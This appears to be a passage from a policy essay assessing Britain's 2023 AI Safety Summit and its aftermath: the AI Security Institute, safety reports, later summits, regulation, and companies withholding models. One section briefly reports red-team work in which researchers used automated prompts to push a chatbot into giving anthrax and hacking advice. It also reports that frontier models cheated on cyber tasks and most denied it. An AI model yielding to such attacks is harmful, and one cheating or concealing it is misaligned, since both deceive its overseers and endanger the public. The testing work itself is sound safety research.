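These arguments suggest a general reply to the charge of showmanship. Most of the leading AI companies were American, and Britain could not order foreign governments to discuss them, so it had to persuade people to come. A famous setting, a prime minister's personal involvement and well-known guests could all help. Clifford recalled that Sunak believed Britain was "small and nimble enough" to act when other AI powers could not.

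*Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, a column in The Independent, made the case most directly. People had predicted that nobody important would come and that the guests would agree on nothing useful. Sunak accepted the risk of embarrassment because the summit was in the national interest. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and a Chinese vice-minister both came. The columnist defended the attention to Musk and the invitation to China on the same grounds, that both were powers Britain had to deal with whether it liked them or not.

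The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, considered the relationships formed around the summit "arguably just as consequential" as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers were their countries' first, and they met diplomats, researchers and executives, including Musk, often for the first time. If personal contact was one of the main benefits, the famous guests were part of the summit's purpose.

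Martin thought the summit might even have influenced Washington. He suggested that Britain's deadline had pushed the Americans to produce President Biden's executive order on AI, which the press said had "upstaged" the summit. The timing fits, though he offered no evidence from inside the White House.

The reply justifies some of the publicity better than the rest. Bletchley Park's history and the early announcement of prominent guests could plausibly have attracted others, although none of the defenders named a government or company that came for that reason. The Musk conversation, held after the delegates had finished, is harder to justify. At most, the offer of it helped secure the attendance of Musk, whose company joined the testing agreement. Martin, who thought the summit "very well executed" overall, called the interview a "silly decision", and Gill asked whether Downing Street had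 needed to give Musk so much control to get it.

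## What later events show

In November 2023 both sides were partly making predictions, and enough has happened since to check them. The defenders expected the summit's institute, scientific report and follow-up meetings to last. The critics doubted that companies would keep promises no law enforced, and Sunak's accusers thought he would end up working for the technology industry. Labour's victory in the July 2024 election was a hard test of the defenders' prediction, because the summit's results then depended on Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham, neither of whom had any reason to protect Sunak's reputation.

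### The institute

Both Labour prime ministers kept the institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Its American counterpart will receive only about $10 million this year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The institute pays most staff no more than £145,000, and many of them gave up far larger salaries at AI companies.

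The same article describes four of the institute's researchers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Another attempt, to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest model, succeeded after about six hours. The institute reports such weaknesses to developers, who try to fix them. By May 2026 it had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested.

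Its researchers also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. In July they checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber-security tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

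The most prominent test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. This is close to what Clifford described to MPs in 2023.

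Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. Burnham went further on 30 November, telling senior MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In 2023 Labour had accused Sunak of angling for a job, so praise from a Labour prime minister carries more weight than praise from the summit's organisers.

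Outsiders cannot fully judge the institute's work. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". It is also hard to know how many of the flaws the companies would have found without help.

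The name change also raised doubt about whether the institute was still doing the job Sunak had given it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said it reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and he added a team to work on criminal misuse, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

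Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, saw this as part of a British retreat from AI safety to match American priorities. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), she points out that the institute removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material, and concludes that it now deals only with security risks.

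That conclusion is too strong. The institute still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people can control them and how they influence people's views. But she is right that the institute lost part of its original remit, because bias was among the first subjects ministers gave it. Mittelstadt's complaint that officials defined safety too narrowly is therefore more accurate now than when he made it.

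### The scientific report and the later summits

Bengio's report has also lasted. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025. About 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, including job losses, environmental damage and a few companies dominating the market. It therefore covers much of what the unions and campaign groups had accused the summit of neglecting.

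The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have clear evidence of a risk, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Sunak had made both arguments, the first to delay regulation and the second to justify a summit about extinction.

The MP Aaron Bell had reason to fear that the report would date immediately. Bengio's team published an update in October 2025 to keep up with new models, and a second full edition on 3 February 2026. The United States withheld its support from that edition. The report's effect on policy is harder to trace than the institute's, partly because the report was not allowed to make recommendations. Rachovitsa considers the report the first authoritative shared account of the science, but names no government decision that followed from it.

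The summits continued too, although their subject changed. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, which made the Bletchley arrangements more specific. France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign it, and so did Britain, which had persuaded 28 countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

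Sunak discussed this with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the Tools and Weapons podcast recorded around May 2026. He called Paris "a slight change away from the agenda" of Bletchley, and thought the Trump administration had come to see any talk of safety as an attack on growth. He also blamed people who had used the safety agenda to pursue social and economic causes. He argued that national security could win support across parties, but that social questions divided politicians along the usual political lines.

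This is partly right, since a narrow agenda helped bring the United States and China together in 2023. But if the later hosts broadened the agenda because many countries cared more about jobs, inclusion or public services than about biological weapons, the change was not simply a failure to keep to the plan.

By the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, safety had become one subject among several. It was the first of the summits to be held in a developing country, and Sunak praised its attention to health care, education and agriculture. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told MPs on his return that its central question had been how to combine adoption and innovation with trust, security and safety.

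Burnham now wants to bring AI safety back through another forum, the G20 group of large economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he plans to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The summits gave governments a regular occasion to meet but did not keep their attention on the risks Sunak had chosen.

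The network of national institutes has had similar trouble. Rachovitsa reports that Britain helped to lead its second and third joint testing exercises, but the United States took part in neither. Sunak told Smith he had hoped the institutes would accept one another's results, so that companies would not have to repeat their tests in every country. The institutes are unlikely to reach that point while the country with the most important developers does not take part.

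### British law and the European alternative

Britain has passed no law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. The government cannot compel a company to hand over a model, require it to report a dangerous incident or stop it releasing a product. The MPs admire the institute but point out that its work depends on cooperation and that it has no power to act when it disagrees with a company's assessment.

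Sunak chose this arrangement. He told Smith that he had wanted testing before release but was "not going to pass any more rules or laws to stop AI". He thought companies trusted the institute with their models because it had technical experts and was not a regulator looking for ways to punish them. Starmer's government largely continued the policy. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, promised not to "stymie business with unnecessary red tape" (*Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). She announced plans for computing power, investment and training but no bill on frontier models.

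By the autumn, ministers had sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." But Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The recent Budget had provided £500 million for frontier testing, cyber-defence and the protection of public services. Burnham still only asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help.

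His tone had changed partly because of a letter from the institute, whose experts warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". Mulgan's argument is that safety research distracts politicians from regulation, whereas in this case government researchers gave a prime minister a reason to call for international rules. But three years of testing had passed without a British law, so Mulgan's concern about delay remains.

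Britain did act on some narrower harms during those years. Narayan took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and Kendall had told Musk's company X to stop its chatbot producing them. Ministers could decide that making such images was wrong without understanding everything about frontier models, as Mittelstadt had argued in 2023.

British officials who want to examine an AI model have to ask for access, but the European Commission can require it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

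Sunak thinks the European law is a mistake. He described it to Smith as hundreds of pages of top-down rules for a technology in its early stages, and cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who he said wanted to weaken or pause it. The harms he fears may be real. The British institute had years of experience with frontier models before the Commission's powers began. The Commission has had those powers for only four months, so it is too early to know whether legal powers without that experience will produce better tests.

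### Whether companies kept their word

Clifford had admitted in 2023 that companies could withdraw from the testing agreement. By May 2024, six months after the summit, MPs were worried that some already had. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models before release and to publish the developer's reasons. The MPs described the refusals only as "suggestions" and added "if true", Computer Weekly reported. Nobody outside government and the companies could confirm the refusals, because the agreement did not require anyone to publish which models the institute had tested.

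A clearer case followed in 2025. At Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to say whether outside bodies had helped test them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the usual safety document and published a six-page version three weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British lawmakers called this "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested the model. Time magazine then established that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

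Part of the dispute was about what counts as deployment. Google had described the March version as a "preview", and the lawmakers asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. A law would normally define the term, and a regulator or court would apply the definition, but with a voluntary commitment the company that made the promise also decides what it means.

Anthropic's record in 2026 contains the best evidence for each side. In April it gave Mythos to the institute. In September it released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Within weeks the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British could test them, according to *White House wants US review before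 UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would receive neither company's new model.

The critics were therefore right that the promises were fragile, but they had mostly imagined companies breaking them for profit. In late September the pressure came from a foreign government. A British law would have given the institute a stronger claim to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it could have required Google to submit the model before selling it in Britain. It is less clear what such a law could do if Washington told an American company to wait. Ministers could keep the model off the British market, but then British businesses couldn't use it and the institute would still not have tested it. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledged that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond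 Britain's reach.

Sunak no longer thinks goodwill is enough. He told Smith that "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore". At a minimum, he said, developers above some threshold should submit their models to an independent expert body, preferably one with links to government. The events of 2026 suggest that governments should have prepared such rules while companies were still cooperating.

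### Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

The prediction that Sunak would go to work for the industry was correct, although the jokes about Musk as his future employer were wrong about the company. By the first half of 2026 Sunak was advising both Microsoft and Anthropic while still an MP, as Elliott reported in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the three AI leaders who met him in Downing Street in 2023, and Smith attended the summit for Microsoft.

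Sunak's later appointments are still weak evidence about his motives in 2023. If he was simply fascinated by AI and worried about its dangers, he would have met the heads of the leading companies, organised a summit and set up an institute. He would have left office knowing more about AI than almost any other politician, so AI companies would naturally want his advice, and he would probably enjoy giving it. If he was looking for his next job all along, he could have done the same things and ended up in the same roles. The appointments make the second explanation a little more likely than it was, because a man who wanted such work would be more certain to take it, but they fit the first almost as well.

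A record of Sunak discussing employment with one of the companies while he was prime minister would be much stronger evidence. So would a decision that favoured them against his officials' advice, but his accusers in 2023 had neither. The jobs are still a concern even if his motives were entirely sincere, because future prime ministers now know that AI companies may want to employ them. That could make them reluctant to offend those companies, perhaps without noticing.

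Sunak's account of the summit, in Tools and Weapons, begins with the meeting in the Cabinet Room. The three executives told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. After thinking about it overnight, he told his staff, "We need to do something about this." Some officials were nervous about organising a summit on a new subject in six months. He chose Bletchley Park partly because he thought it would attract people in technology. He had already wanted Britain to be "positioning itself well" on AI, and he evidently saw no conflict between dealing with the risks and promoting the country.

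Sunak was defending his record as prime minister to an executive of a company he advises, and not all of his recollections were accurate. He said companies had agreed to share their models before deployment, but the statement they accepted in 2023 was more cautious. He also thought X had streamed his conversation with Musk live, although The Irish News reported at the time that it was not broadcast live. He called that evening "one of the more stressful jobs I had as prime minister" and praised Musk as thoughtful and constructive. When he defended Anthropic's handling of Mythos, he acknowledged his interest by saying, "I would say this, wouldn't I?"

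Sunak told Elliott that he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming" and what it would mean for families and public services. He now thinks AI could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that a prime minister should make preparing for this one of perhaps three personal priorities. He wants lower taxes on employment, so that companies have less reason to replace people with software.
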